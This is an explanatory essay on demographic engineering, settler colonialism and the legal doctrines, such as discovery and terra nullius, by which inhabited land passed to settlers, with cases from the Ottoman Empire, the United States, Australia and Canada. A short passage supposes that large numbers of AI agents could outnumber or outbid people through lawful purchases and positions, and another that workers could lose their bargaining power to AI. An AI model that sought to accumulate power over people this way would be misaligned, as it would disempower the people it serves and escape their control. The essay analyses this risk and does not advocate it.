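# Demographic engineering and settlement: how groups have lost power without open conquest, and what this suggests about AI agents

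## What is demographic engineering, and when does it count as non-violent?

Demographic engineering is policy to change the size or share of a group in a territory so as to change who holds power there. Governments have pursued it by bringing settlers in and driving other people out, by rewarding births in one community, by deciding who counts as a citizen, by moving borders and by adjusting the census. Some of these policies involved massacre, but others needed little more than a new law or a new definition on a census form.

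The practice is much older than the term "demographic engineering", which dates only from the 1990s. Sigalas and Toumarkine (2008), in *Ingénierie démographique, génocide, nettoyage ethnique*, trace the term to American university departments that studied minorities, genocide and the resolution of ethnic conflicts. But in September 1572 the Ottoman government had already ordered one family in ten from several provinces of Anatolia to move to Cyprus, which its army had just taken. According to Şeker's *Forced Population Movements in the Ottoman Empire and the Early Turkish Republic*, officials were to choose peasants and craftsmen, who would pay no taxes for their first two years on the island.

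### What the main authors mean by it

The best-known phrase on the subject is the economist Milica Bookman's "inter-ethnic war of numbers". It is central to Bookman (1997), *The Demographic Struggle for Power*, and her article *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power* summarises the reasoning. Each group tries to increase its political and economic power relative to the others by becoming larger relative to them. The country's total population matters less, so a group can win this contest while shrinking if its rivals shrink faster.

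*Political Demography, Demographic Engineering* (2001), by the political scientist Myron Weiner and the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, is written from the perspective of state security. It defines demographic engineering as any state policy meant to affect the size, composition, distribution or growth rate of a population. In a passage quoted by Şeker, Weiner and Teitelbaum add that the state must have caused the population movement deliberately. This excludes people moving to another region for higher wages. It also excludes people fleeing a famine that the government failed to relieve, or making way for a large dam, even though the state contributed to their leaving in both cases.

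These authors differ on who can do the engineering. Weiner and Teitelbaum require a state, while Bookman writes of ethnic groups, which may or may not control one. The wider view fits the evidence better, because churches, companies and nationalist movements have also sponsored settlers or workers by sending, inviting or paying for them. The authors also differ on which purposes count. Şeker includes intervention for economic reasons, such as the Ottoman settlement of nomadic tribes in the eighteenth century to raise farm output. Under the definition at the head of this section, that policy counts only so far as it also aimed at control. It partly did, because the government also wanted domestic security.

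Demographic engineering changes a territory's population, often under a ruler who already holds the territory and wants to keep it. It often accompanies conquest, but conquest changes the ruler and may leave the population as it was. The Cyprus decree was demographic engineering, though it would have been impossible without conquest.

A single refugee's movement can involve both ordinary migration and demographic engineering. After the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, more than a million Muslims left the Balkans for Ottoman territory. The Ottoman government had neither planned nor wanted their flight, but it did plan where to settle them. Officials placed refugees along the borders and around the Straits, and in some districts, Şeker writes, they settled them in a ring around non-Muslims to prevent a non-Muslim majority. The distinction depends on intent, which is hard to prove even though it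 is easy to allege.

Some scholars reject the concept altogether. Bertaux (2013), in *Demographic Knowledge, 'Race Suicide' and the Making of Racial Jews*, objects that using one label for the slave trade, forced assimilation and genocide removes each from its historical context. Her deeper objection is that writers who describe history as a struggle between "populations" treat ethnic groups as natural units that existed before politics, when officials and demographers often drew the lines between them. She points to fascist Italy, where the administrators of the 1938 racial laws had to invent a first generation of cleanly separate "Aryans" and "Jews" before they could classify anyone's descendants. She argues that calling the Holocaust an ethnic conflict concedes to the Nazis that "Aryans" were an ethnic group.

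Sigalas and Toumarkine also worry that "demographic engineering" can be a euphemism. In Turkey, historians have been able to use the term to discuss events that the state does not allow them to call genocide, although some use both words. Both criticisms are sound, but neither is a reason to drop the term. Anyone who uses it should say plainly whether people died and who defined the groups.

### The instruments

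Moving people in is the most visible method. Some newcomers are settlers in the strict sense, people who come to stay and to live under a political order they create themselves. Others come as labourers or refugees and have little say in how a government uses their presence.

Methods of removing a group range from subsidised emigration to deportation and killing. Selective taxes, or restrictions on employment and property, can work more slowly by making life so hard for the group that its members leave without an expulsion order.

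A government or a community can shift the balance between groups by encouraging one to have more children or discouraging another from having them. Bookman calls the encouragement of births a "relatively non-intrusive" method. It is also slow, because a child born under such a policy will not be old enough to vote or fight for nearly two decades.

A legislature can change who counts politically without moving anyone, by granting citizenship to newcomers or withdrawing it from families who have lived there for generations. The political scientist Theodore Wright's list of methods for India, which Bookman reproduces, includes changes to the definition of citizenship alongside religious conversion and marriage into the community. All three change who belongs to a group while people stay in their homes.

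A state can also change the makeup of its population by moving its borders. It can cut off a district where many of its opponents live, or annex one where many of its supporters live.

The last instrument is the census, which Bookman ranks as the least intrusive because officials can enlarge or shrink a group on paper by changing a definition. The groups being counted can also influence the numbers. Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia boycotted censuses in the early 1990s, which left them free to claim a larger population than the official figures showed. Bulgaria and Greece, meanwhile, reported far fewer Turks within their borders than the Turkish government did.

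The British demographer Paul Morland, in *Demographic Engineering* (2014), separates "hard" engineering, which creates, moves or destroys people, from "soft" engineering, which moves the political or identity boundaries around them. His hard cases include the expatriation of "Indian" Tamils from Sri Lanka, the encouragement of Catholic emigration from Northern Ireland, and the high birth rates of both Jews and Arabs in Israel and Palestine. His soft cases include the partition of Ireland, Israel's withdrawal from Gaza, and the United States' careful choice of which parts of conquered Mexico to annex.

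"Hard" and "soft" describe what a policy alters, not how much suffering it causes. A child allowance for one ethnic group and genocide are both hard engineering, while a partition is soft engineering even if many people die in it.

### How numbers become power

Bookman holds that a group's power rises with its relative size in rich and poor countries and under every type of political system. This broad claim leaves open how size turns into power. The four main routes are votes, land, labour and armed strength.

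A larger group has more votes, so it elects more representatives and laws come to reflect its interests. It also has easier access to the courts, the civil service and the police, while a very small group may not be recognized as a group at all. Group size matters even more when people dispute which state a territory should belong to. Bookman warns that as long as nationalists believe a region's ethnic make-up decides its right to self-determination, they will try to make that region ethnically pure.

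A group that dominates a district tends to control its raw materials, industrial sites and urban development, especially where the central government has handed powers down. Groups also use residence to argue for ownership. During the war in Bosnia, all three sides cited the size of their populations to claim more territory. But a small group can also hold a great deal of land if it has money or a favourable law.

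Workers who do the work a place depends on have leverage because they can withhold their labour. A sponsor who can bring in other workers takes that leverage away. Governments have also attacked a group's livelihood directly. Şeker describes how, on the eve of the First World War, the Committee of Union and Progress, the nationalist party that ruled the Ottoman Empire, set out to disrupt the economic activities of Ottoman Greeks as part of a campaign to uproot them.

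Armed strength is the oldest way for a group to gain power from its numbers. Morland speaks of the weight of numbers "either of soldiers or voters", and in an empire without elections only the number of soldiers mattered. Ottoman officials wanted Muslim refugees near the Straits because loyal villagers on a frontier could supply an army, watch a road and deny shelter to rebels.

None of the four works automatically. A majority without the vote may have no political power. The political scientist Abdo Baaklini, writing on Lebanon, observed that a group can stay dominant whatever its size by holding on to key unelected posts or shaping the electoral rules. Bookman drew the more hopeful conclusion that if constitutions cut the link between size and power, the motive for the war of numbers would disappear.

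Where the link holds, the change can be quick. Suppose a sponsor brings 5,000 settlers a year into a place that already has 100,000 residents. With no natural growth in either group, the settlers make up a third of the population after 10 years (50,000 out of 150,000) and equal the original residents in number after 20 (20 × 5,000 = 100,000).

The settlers could match the residents in votes before they match them in number. If all the settlers are adults with the vote, and 40,000 of the residents are children, this happens after 12 years. Births delay parity in total population. If both groups grow by 2 per cent a year, the settlers reach it in year 26. If only the residents grow, for example because the newcomers are single labourers who have no children there, the settlers never reach it. The gap narrows to just under 19,000 around year 47 and then widens again. A sponsor who wants a majority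 therefore has good reason to send families.

### Three degrees of force

The same demographic change can involve very different amounts of force, so it helps to sort cases into three levels.

- **Direct violence** means killing, injuring or physically expelling people. During and after their war of independence in the 1820s, Greek nationalists massacred Muslims, forced others to leave and seized their land.
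- **Background coercion** is force that nobody uses in a given transaction but that someone would use against anyone who refused its result. Ottoman officials who settled refugees around a Christian village did not have to touch the villagers, who knew that they could not send the newcomers away.
- **Neither** applies when a community urges its own members to have larger families and nobody pays a penalty for ignoring the advice.

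In everyday speech, an episode counts as non-violent if it involves no direct violence. Most of the disputed cases meet this low standard, though they still depend on soldiers or police in the background. Sigalas and Toumarkine draw a similar distinction between mass violence, which is physical, exceptional and destructive of civilians' lives, health or property, and administrative violence, which a power exercises regularly through the institutions it controls. Their second category is broader than background coercion because it also includes symbolic acts, such as suppressing a minority's place names or language.

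It also matters who is threatened. The Cyprus decree forced the settlers themselves to go. Many settlers in history have been victims of one policy while being used to carry out another.

A verdict of "non-violent" also applies only to a stated place and period, and may not hold for the decade before or after. The Muslim refugees whom Ottoman officials settled in Anatolia and Macedonia had often escaped massacre in the Balkans, so a settlement that looked orderly there depended on direct violence elsewhere. Less violent policies can also precede violence. Sigalas and Toumarkine cite research on the Chams, Muslim Albanians in north-western Greece, which found that years of state projects to absorb such minorities helped create the conditions for the Chams' violent expulsion in 1944.

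The hardest cases concern property. Taken literally, background coercion covers every land sale in a country with police, since officers will remove a seller who takes the money and refuses to leave, though few people would call an ordinary house purchase coercive. The sales that later generations came to regard as dispossession differ from ordinary purchases in who wrote the law behind them, whether the seller could realistically have refused, and whether the people who stood to lose could change the rules. If the buyers wrote the law and the sellers had no vote, the sale belongs on the middle step, even if the paperwork was correct.

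Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in the mildest end of this scale. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue goals over many steps. It does not have to grow up or travel, and its operator can run many copies of it. If large numbers of agents came to earn money, buy things and hold positions, they might outnumber or outbid people solely through boundary-respecting acts, which violate nobody's body, property or legal rights.

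## How does replacing a people differ from ruling and exploiting them?

Settler colonialism is colonization that aims to replace the resident population on its land, not to live off its labour. A ruler who lives off the work of a conquered people has to keep them alive and in place. Settlers who mean to farm the land themselves don't need the residents, who occupy land the settlers want.

The best-known account of how replacing a people differs from ruling and exploiting them is Patrick Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). Wolfe was a historian who worked in Australia, and his argument draws a good deal on that country.

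### Wolfe's argument

Wolfe starts from the premise that settlers want land. They may also want workers, but they can find those elsewhere. In an interview with The Pinky Show, *What is settler colonialism*, he pointed out that the colonization of Native Americans, which gave settlers land, went together with the enslavement of Africans, which gave them labour.

The residents are therefore an obstacle simply by being there. They occupy the land, they have the older claim to it, and each of their children is another claimant. Wolfe illustrated this with American racial rules. A slave's children added to the owner's wealth, so the rules made anyone with any African ancestry black. An Indian's children added to the number of people with a claim to land, so the rules made a person with a non-Indian ancestor less of an Indian.

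Wolfe used "elimination" for all the ways settlers and their governments can get rid of a native people, including killing and expulsion. A government can also take children from their families and raise them in the settlers' language and religion, or tighten the rules about who counts as native until few people qualify. In the interview, Wolfe described assimilation as "a way of getting rid of them by converting them into settlers". The individuals survive, but the people may cease to exist as a community with land and a claim to govern itself. Wolfe therefore distinguished elimination from genocide, though he held that elimination had sometimes taken that form.

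Wolfe's most quoted line is that invasion is "a structure not an event". A conquest ends, but settlers keep the land and go on making rules for the people who lost it, so the pressure on those people continues in new forms after the fighting stops and after the colony becomes independent. According to Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, Wolfe developed this idea in response to events in Australia. The country's High Court recognized Aboriginal title to land in the Mabo case in 1992, and legislation followed in 1993. Only people who could prove a continuous presence on their land could benefit, so those whom settlers had driven off most completely had the weakest claim. Wolfe concluded that the reform tied Aboriginal people more tightly into the settlers' order.

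Settlers make their own political order, while migrants have to fit into one that already exists. Lorenzo Veracini, a historian who co-founded the journal *Settler Colonial Studies*, adds that settlers claim the right to make law wherever they live. On this view, ten thousand settlers who bring their own courts and parliament may have a greater effect on a country than a million migrants who accept the residents' institutions.

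Veracini and Wolfe disagreed about how to classify people who came against their will. Wolfe counted everyone who was not native as a settler, including slaves, because their presence helped to dispossess the natives whatever they wanted. Veracini put those who came against their will in a third group, separate from natives and settlers. His version better shows who held power, since an enslaved worker on a Georgia plantation had no say in making laws.

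### India, Australia and the cases in between

British India and Australia show the contrast clearly. The British in India never came near 1 per cent of the population. Their government drew much of its revenue from a tax on land that Indians farmed, and would have had little to collect without them. *Settler Economies in World History* (Lloyd, Metzer and Sutch, 2013) places South Asia among the colonies where the population remained predominantly indigenous and local societies survived more or less intact.

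Australia, with its temperate climate and abundant land, drew many British migrants who wanted that land for themselves. As they spread in the 1800s, they fought the Aboriginal population with a violence that Schayegh calls "exceptionally intense if not genocidal". Wolfe's theory fits this history closely, but Schayegh objects that Wolfe generalized from a country that was unusual both in its violence and in how British its settlers were.

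South Africa fits this distinction less well. White settlers took most of the land, but their farms and mines depended on African workers, and whites never became the majority. Wolfe classed it as a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony, though specialists on the country dispute this. Its apartheid governments wanted both the land and the labour. Laws passed in 1951 and 1959 led to the appointment of chiefs and eventually to subordinate statelets for black South Africans. The government could then treat black workers as citizens of somewhere else while white employers kept using their labour. This was much like the reclassification Wolfe described, but officials applied it to people the economy needed.

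In French Algeria the balance shifted over time from replacement towards exploitation. The army's campaigns after 1830 killed so many people that Schayegh calls them genocidal in structure, though perhaps not in intention. Later the settlers, mostly of Italian, Spanish or Maltese origin, lived as a minority among Muslims and relied on their labour. Lloyd and colleagues note that settlers in colonies of this type needed the home government to secure their oversized landholdings and supply of cheap workers.

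Working side by side did not reconcile Algerians and European settlers. In August 1955, during the war of independence, Algerian workers at the mining centre of El-Halia killed thirty-seven Europeans they had known for years, including children. French soldiers and settler militias massacred thousands of Muslims in revenge, and seven years later France withdrew from Algeria.

### Is there one logic, and whose is it?

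In *Settling for Less*, the political scientist Lachlan McNamee criticizes Wolfe for treating settlers and the state as a single actor. Settlers want land now, while a government wants security and revenue at the lowest cost and may see settlers as people who start expensive wars. Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025), a review of the book, gives several examples of governments holding settlers back. In 1763 the British Crown restricted settlement west of the Appalachian mountains to save on military spending. In Taiwan the Qing dynasty redrew the line between Chinese settlers and the island's natives four times between 1750 and 1790. In McNamee's theory, states take the lead in sending settlers mainly when they fear losing a contested territory.

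Settlers may often have led the killing in defiance of the capital, but Sen (2023), in *Settling for less*, questions whether this shows that the state itself was averse to elimination.

*Beyond Settler Colonialism* (Prior, 2019) discusses a memorandum that suggests a people can be replaced without a war. In 1789 Henry Knox, the United States secretary of war, advised George Washington against sending an army to destroy the Indian nations along the Wabash River. Such a war would probably have spread, and the government could not pay for it. Knox proposed buying the land over about fifty years instead. He expected that as white settlement came closer, game would become scarce, the Indians would sell their hunting grounds cheaply, and very few of them would eventually remain. Knox disagreed with the more violent settlers about method and expense, but he expected and planned for the same result.

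McNamee's distinction therefore explains a good deal about when and how settlement proceeds, but it does not show that governments wanted the residents to stay. Governments and settlers did sometimes want different outcomes, as when Australia handed power to local leaders in its part of New Guinea after few Australians had wanted to settle there. Choquette (2023) also worries, in *Le colonialisme vu d’Asie*, that a theory built on Indonesia and China may draw attention away from indigenous claims in northern countries.

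Many historians doubt that any single logic can cover so many places. Cooper (2024), in *Lachlan McNamee. Settling for Less. Why States Colonize and Why They Stop*, credits McNamee with exposing flaws in the concept of settler colonialism, but thinks McNamee also defines colonization too narrowly. Empires used several methods and shifted between them. Britain ruled Ghana with few settlers, Rhodesia was a settler colony, and Kenya had districts of both kinds. If the same officials could choose either method, we may learn less about their aims from the label "settler colony" than Wolfe supposed.

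The choice of cases is also a problem. Schayegh observes that scholars in this field tend to count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became the majority and won independence. This leaves out settlers who failed, such as those in Algeria and Angola, and makes elimination look more inevitable than it was. Of the 243 articles that *Settler Colonial Studies* published from 2011 to 2021, 84 per cent dealt with Israel and Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

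Veracini answers that every actual colony mixes exploitation and displacement, and that the "pure" settler colony is a category for analysis, not a description of any one place. That is a fair defence, but if both motives are always present, a historian has to show which one prevailed in a given district and decade, and cannot infer it from the type of colony.

Scholars of indigenous history object that a theory about elimination obscures the people who survived. Some accuse Wolfe and Veracini of mistaking what settlers intended for what happened. Prior says the theory echoes the myth of the "vanishing Indian". He argues that Native American nations helped shape the early American states, because colonial governments learned to exercise sovereign powers by making war and treaties with them. Knox predicted that Indians east of the Mississippi would soon exist only in history books, but Cherokee,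 Seminole and Haudenosaunee communities live there today.

Wolfe's defenders can reply that surviving pressure does not show the pressure was absent. Wolfe did accept that native people acted on their own behalf, but he seldom studied what they did. McNamee's work has a similar gap. The review in Spectre criticizes him for not asking when residents fight, flee or turn to sabotage, although each choice changes how difficult settlement is.

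Outside universities, the dispute is largely about guilt, and often about Israel. The critic Adam Kirsch, whose book was reviewed in The Christian Century, says the theory has become more a religion than a discipline, with colonization as an original sin that later generations inherit. A reply in Boston Review (2025) accused him of trying to make the idea disappear. What people today owe for past dispossession is a real question, but the answer doesn't affect whether Wolfe's account of how settlers took land is correct.

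### The bargaining power of needed workers

Residents have power over rulers who need their labour because they can withhold it. They have no such power over settlers who want their land and don't need their labour, and those settlers gain if the residents leave.

Even in Australia, some Aboriginal people had power because settlers relied on their labour. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen, Aboriginal workers in the cattle country of the Northern Territory, went on strike for equal pay and won with the help of trade unions. A community that settlers had pushed aside to make room for sheep could not strike, because the settlers did not employ it. Most people who live by wages could end up in the same position if AI systems came to do most paid work.

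Rulers can still treat people brutally when they need their labour. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned privately from 1885 to 1908, depended entirely on African labour. Its managers used extreme violence to force people to work, and several hundred thousand people died, perhaps millions. Schayegh uses this case to argue that exploitation and elimination overlap, since a ruler who works people to death also treats them as expendable. Colonial governments did have an interest in keeping their workers alive, and some fought sleeping sickness partly for that reason, but a ruler can protect workers without giving them any say.

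A ruler will concede no more to workers than the cheapest alternative to their consent would cost. If losing their work would cost the ruler 100, replacing them 60, and forcing them to work 30, the ruler will concede at most 30, however essential the work is. In the Congo, forcing people to work cost little. In South Africa, most of the Chinese labourers who came to work under heavy restrictions arrived in 1904, and by 1910 they had gone home. Over the following decade, employers and officials extended many of those restrictions to 263,000 "foreign native labourers" in the gold mines.

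Residents whose labour nobody wants may still be able to make themselves hard to remove. The nations on the Wabash did not work for the United States, yet Knox preferred to pay them because they could fight and because he recognized that they had rights to the soil. The leverage that comes from being able to fight lasts only while war is expensive, and it weakens as the settlers grow in number.

Algerians and black South Africans were the majority as well as a source of labour, so it is hard to say how far their labour helped them regain power. The two advantages were connected, because settlers who depended on local workers could not drive them all out without losing that labour. The local population therefore remained large enough to win power by war in Algeria and, in the end, by voting in South Africa.

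## How did law treat inhabited land as free to take?

Henry Knox advised Washington to buy the Wabash nations' land because he accepted that they had a right to it. British governors in Australia usually bought nothing and treated the land as the Crown's from the start. The doctrine of discovery supported Knox's policy. Under it, a colonizing power admitted that the residents occupied their land but claimed the sole right to buy it from them. The Australian policy was supported by terra nullius, Latin for "land belonging to no one", under which the colonizing power denied that there was any owner or sovereign to buy from.

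People often confuse the two doctrines because both ended with settlers holding the land. Under one, residents had a right of occupancy and could refuse to sell, so a government that wanted their land had to pay them, fight them or wait. Under the other, the courts did not count residents as owners, so they had no legal right to the land that they could sell or withhold.

### Johnson v. M'Intosh

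The United States Supreme Court set out the doctrine of discovery in 1823, in a dispute to which no Indian was a party. The plaintiffs relied on two purchases that investors had made before American independence. The official report, *Johnson and Graham's Lessee v. William M'Intosh*, lists the facts both sides accepted. In 1773 the Illinois nation sold two large tracts for goods or money worth at least 24,000 dollars. The negotiations were public and lasted a month, and sworn government interpreters explained the deed. In 1775 the Piankeshaws, who lived along the Wabash, made a similar sale to a group that included the governor of Virginia. The buyers seem to have been unsure of the law, since both deeds granted the land either to them or to the king for their use, whichever was more legal.

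William M'Intosh bought the same land from the United States government in 1818, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, and the heirs of one of the original buyers sued to evict him.

In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He conceded that the chiefs had authority to sell and that their tribes rightfully possessed the land. He asked only whether a private person could buy from them a title that American courts would enforce.

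His answer began with the European powers, several of which wanted American land and needed a rule to keep from fighting each other over it. They agreed that discovery gave the discovering government title against all other European governments, so only that government could buy the land from its residents. The residents remained "the rightful occupants of the soil" and could use it as they liked, but they could no longer choose whom to sell it to.

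The rule thus bound people who had never agreed to it. Marshall defended it by citing what governments had done. English kings had granted land in America while Indians lived on it, and Virginia had opened an office to sell land in Kentucky when Indians claimed and possessed every acre there. He added that two parties cannot both hold absolute title to the same land, so if the government had always had the power to grant it, the Indians must have held something less than absolute title.

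Marshall did not claim that this was just, and he admitted that it might seem extravagant to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest. But he wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," and he thought judges could not question the principle once most people's property depended on it.

Marshall also offered an excuse, that the Indians were "fierce savages" whom settlers could neither absorb nor govern. This fits badly with the agreed facts, in which the sellers had known boundaries, negotiated in public for a month and divided the payment among themselves. His history is also questionable. *Order, Economy, and Legality*, an essay on the website Doctrine of Discovery, points out that English colonists often bought land from tribes during their first 150 years in North America, which suggests that they thought the tribes had a title to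 sell. Marshall attributed the surviving Indian titles in New England to weak government and long possession.

Marshall could have decided the case on narrower grounds. A royal proclamation of 1763 had forbidden British subjects to buy land in the region, and both purchases came later. The tribes had also ceded the land to the United States by treaty. He reasoned that anyone who bought from a tribe held the land under the tribe's law, so the tribe could take it back and no American court could intervene.

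### What a single buyer does to the price

The ruling did not require Indians to sell. An article from the Independent Institute notes that the ban on private purchases gave them some protection against fraudulent land companies. But it also prevented them from considering competing offers and bargaining for a higher price.

Suppose a nation would sell a tract for anything over $10,000, and settlers would pay $100,000 for it. If settlers could bid against each other, the price would rise towards $100,000. But if only the government may buy, it can offer a little over $10,000 and resell the land for almost ten times as much. The nation can hold out for a better price, but the government can usually wait longer, and waiting may lower the price. If nearby settlement drives away the game, the tract may be worth only $4,000 to the nation, and the government can then buy it for little more than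 that. Knox had counted on this process, and Marshall described it as having already happened.

*The dark side of efficiency* (Kades, 2000), a study of the case, opens with Alexis de Tocqueville's bitter remark that Americans had dispossessed the Indians "tranquilly, legally, philanthropically" and without shedding blood. The claim about bloodshed was false, and Marshall himself referred to frequent and bloody wars. Even when a purchase was peaceful, the threat of force affected the price, because the government was the only permitted buyer and also had an army.

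American judges later disagreed about how strong the right of occupancy was. Singer's *Indian Title* quotes an 1835 Supreme Court opinion that called it as sacred as white people's full ownership. In the Tee-Hit-Ton case of 1955, the same court described such occupancy as "permission from the whites" and denied that it was a property right. Under that ruling, the government could take land without compensation if Congress had never formally recognized the Indians' title.

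### From papal bulls to a repudiation

Many scholars trace the doctrine of discovery to three papal decrees, or bulls. The first two (1452 and 1455) authorized Portugal to conquer non-Christian peoples and gave it exclusive rights along the African coast. The third, *Inter Caetera* (1493), assigned newly found lands in the west to Spain. English kings used a similar religious test without relying on these grants. In 1496 Henry VII commissioned the Cabots, a family of navigators, to take possession of countries unknown to Christians. Later English charters excluded land only if a Christian prince already held it.

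How much the bulls mattered is uncertain. Marshall observed that Spain did not rest its title solely on the Pope's grant, but also argued from discovery in its disputes with other powers. The Vatican repudiated the doctrine in March 2023. Its *Joint Statement on the “Doctrine of Discovery”* says that the doctrine was never Catholic teaching and that colonial powers manipulated the bulls for political purposes. It cites a 1537 bull in which Paul III declared that Indians must keep their liberty and property. It also acknowledges that the earlier bulls did not adequately reflect the equal dignity of indigenous peoples, and that church authorities sometimes failed to oppose the abuses. The repudiation returned no land, because American titles depend on statutes and court rulings.

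### Terra nullius in Australia

In June 1835 John Batman, acting for a group of investors from Tasmania, made a treaty with Aboriginal elders near what is now Melbourne. He claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres for blankets, knives, flour and other goods, with more to follow each year. The elders may have understood the ceremony as permission for visitors to pass through. In August Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, proclaimed that such treaties were void against the Crown. He described the land as vacant and belonging to the Crown, and called anyone who occupied it without permission a trespasser.

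Marshall would also have rejected Batman's title, but his doctrine would have required the government to acquire the residents' right of occupancy by purchase or war. Bourke's government considered the land vacant and then sold it to settlers without buying it from anyone.

The Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for British colonies, gave a legal justification in Cooper v Stuart (1889). The case concerned whether the government could take back ten acres of an old land grant for a park, and no Aboriginal person took part. Lord Watson remarked that New South Wales had been practically unoccupied in 1788, without settled inhabitants or settled law. This made it a "settled" colony, where English law applied at once. In a conquered colony, the residents' own law would have continued until the Crown changed it.

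The description kept its legal force even when a judge heard evidence against it. In Milirrpum v Nabalco (1971), Yolngu clans sued over a bauxite mine on the Gove Peninsula in the Northern Territory. Justice Richard Blackburn accepted that they had an elaborate system of law, but ruled against them because he considered himself bound by the earlier classification and did not think their relationship to the land amounted to property. LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the constitution* recounts that the defeat prompted an inquiry, which led to a 1976 statute under which land in the Northern Territory began to return to its traditional owners.

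In 1975 the International Court of Justice advised the United Nations that Western Sahara had not been terra nullius when Spain colonized it in the 1880s. States of that period did not treat land as ownerless if its inhabitants had a social and political organization, and Spain had made agreements with local chiefs. The court also rejected Moroccan and Mauritanian claims to sovereignty, but Morocco later took and settled most of the territory.

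The Australian High Court drew on this opinion in Mabo v Queensland (No 2). Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people from Murray Island, in the Torres Strait, had begun the case in 1982. Queensland argued that their land had become the Crown's when Queensland annexed the island in 1879. Six of the seven judges rejected that argument in June 1992.

Justice Gerard Brennan treated sovereignty and ownership as separate questions. The legal scholar Garth Nettheim (1992) noted in *Mabo case* that the plaintiffs had not challenged Australian sovereignty, which Brennan thought no domestic court could review. But in a passage Nettheim reproduces, Brennan reasoned that the Crown could have become owner of all the land only if nobody had been occupying it. People had been, so their title survived annexation. Australian law came close to Marshall's position of 1823, since the residents had a real right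 to the land but the Crown could still extinguish it.

### Did colonists use the term?

The Australian Dictionary of Biography describes terra nullius as having been central to Australian law since 1788. The historian Henry Reynolds did much to spread this view with *The Law of the Land* (1987). Michael Connor replied in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005) that colonists had not used the phrase and modern historians had read it back into the past.

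Connor has a good case about the phrase "terra nullius", which appears in neither Bourke's proclamation nor Cooper v Stuart. International lawyers began using it mainly from the late nineteenth century. But colonial governments did give away inhabited land without buying it, whatever they called the practice.

The British did not consistently believe that the country was empty, either. James Cook's 1768 instructions were to take possession with the consent of the inhabitants, but he claimed the east coast in 1770 without it. The 1836 document that founded South Australia preserved Aboriginal people's right to occupy their land, but colonists largely ignored it. The British probably began taking land before judges developed a legal theory to justify it.

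### What Australians got back

In Mabo, the High Court held that native title had ended wherever the Crown had made a grant inconsistent with it, as the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court overturns 200 years of common law* explains. The decision therefore did not return land that governments had already granted to others, and home owners in Sydney kept their titles. The Native Title Act of 1993 let Aboriginal people claim land that governments had not sold or granted away. Sean Brennan (2026), in *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that the High Court entered a period of "judicial retrenchment" on native title about a decade after Mabo.

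In March 2025 Commonwealth v Yunupingu made compensation possible for some of the land that Mabo had left with others. The Gumatj clan of the Yolngu had claimed compensation for grants and appropriations on the Gove Peninsula between 1939 and 1969. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131*, the High Court held that extinguishing native title could amount to an acquisition of property, for which the constitution requires just terms. This is nearly the opposite of the US Supreme Court's decision in Tee-Hit-Ton.

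Fellows and Mills, in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, say the ruling exposes the national government to significant liability for its acts in territories since the early 1900s. The ruling has limited reach in the Australian states, which carried out most of the extinguishment of native title before 1975. Allens' *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions* (2025) points out that state constitutions contain no just-terms requirement. The judgment also did not invalidate private companies' approvals to use the land.

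The compensation owners receive for their land depends heavily on how judges value it, as a case in Western Australia shows. The state allowed the Fortescue company to develop an iron-ore mine on Yindjibarndi land before the company and the Yindjibarndi had reached an agreement. The Yindjibarndi sought more than A$1.8 billion, over A$800 million of it for economic loss. Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title* reports that in July 2026 the Federal Court awarded them A$150 million for cultural loss but only A$136,757, plus interest, for economic loss. The judge started from the ordinary value of the land and refused to consider what a miner would have paid for the owners' consent. This resembles the single-buyer effect, since the people giving up the land get little of what it is worth to the company that wants it. Both the Yindjibarndi and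 the state have appealed.

### Canada's dispute over private land

In Canada, Indigenous nations claiming title to land must prove that they exclusively occupied it before Britain asserted sovereignty. The Nuchatlaht, a nation of fewer than 200 people when they sued in 2017, claimed about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that their evidence included 8,386 trees with marks of past use, such as stripped bark. The trial judge recognized title to less than 12 square kilometres, mostly along the coast. In April 2026 an appeal court granted the whole claim, and in October the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the province's appeal.

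The Nuchatlaht had left private property out of their claim, but the area claimed in Cowichan Tribes v. Canada includes private land in Richmond, near Vancouver. According to Stefaniuk's *Cowichan Tribes v Canada* (2026), the Crown granted away the site of a Cowichan village between 1871 and 1914, much of it without the Cowichan's knowledge or agreement. In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young declared that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to part of the area. She found government and city titles there defective. She left private titles in place because the Cowichan had not challenged them, and told the province to negotiate over how to reconcile private titles with Aboriginal title.

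Critics say this still harms the owners. John Carpay, in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, writes that nobody has recorded a sale in the area since the ruling and that appraisers have modelled falls of 40 to 70 per cent in commercial values. Carpay heads an advocacy group and wants the ruling overturned. Head Topics' *Cowichan Tribes vs Attorney General Ruling Implications Under New BC Government* cites the lawyer James Hickling, who says the claim does not threaten private property. The province's new Conservative government has promised to protect private owners but has not made clear what this means for negotiations with the Cowichan.

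In December 2025 an appeal court in New Brunswick took the opposite view and refused to declare Aboriginal title over private land claimed by the Wolastoqey Nation. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the Wolastoqey's appeal in May 2026. The headline of CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) overstates this, because a refusal to hear a case does not settle the legal question for the country.

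The New Brunswick court reasoned, much as Marshall had, that two exclusive rights cannot exist in the same land. It left open the possibility that the government would have to compensate the Aboriginal nation while private owners kept their titles. Justice Young, however, held that Aboriginal and private title can coexist. The federal and provincial governments and the city of Richmond are appealing her ruling, and Carpay says the main arguments are scheduled for November 2027.

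## How did people lose their land through legal sales?

American law treated the reservations as Indian land that only the government could buy. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million by 1934. Most of the lost land changed hands through agreements, deeds and tax auctions, and soldiers took little of it.

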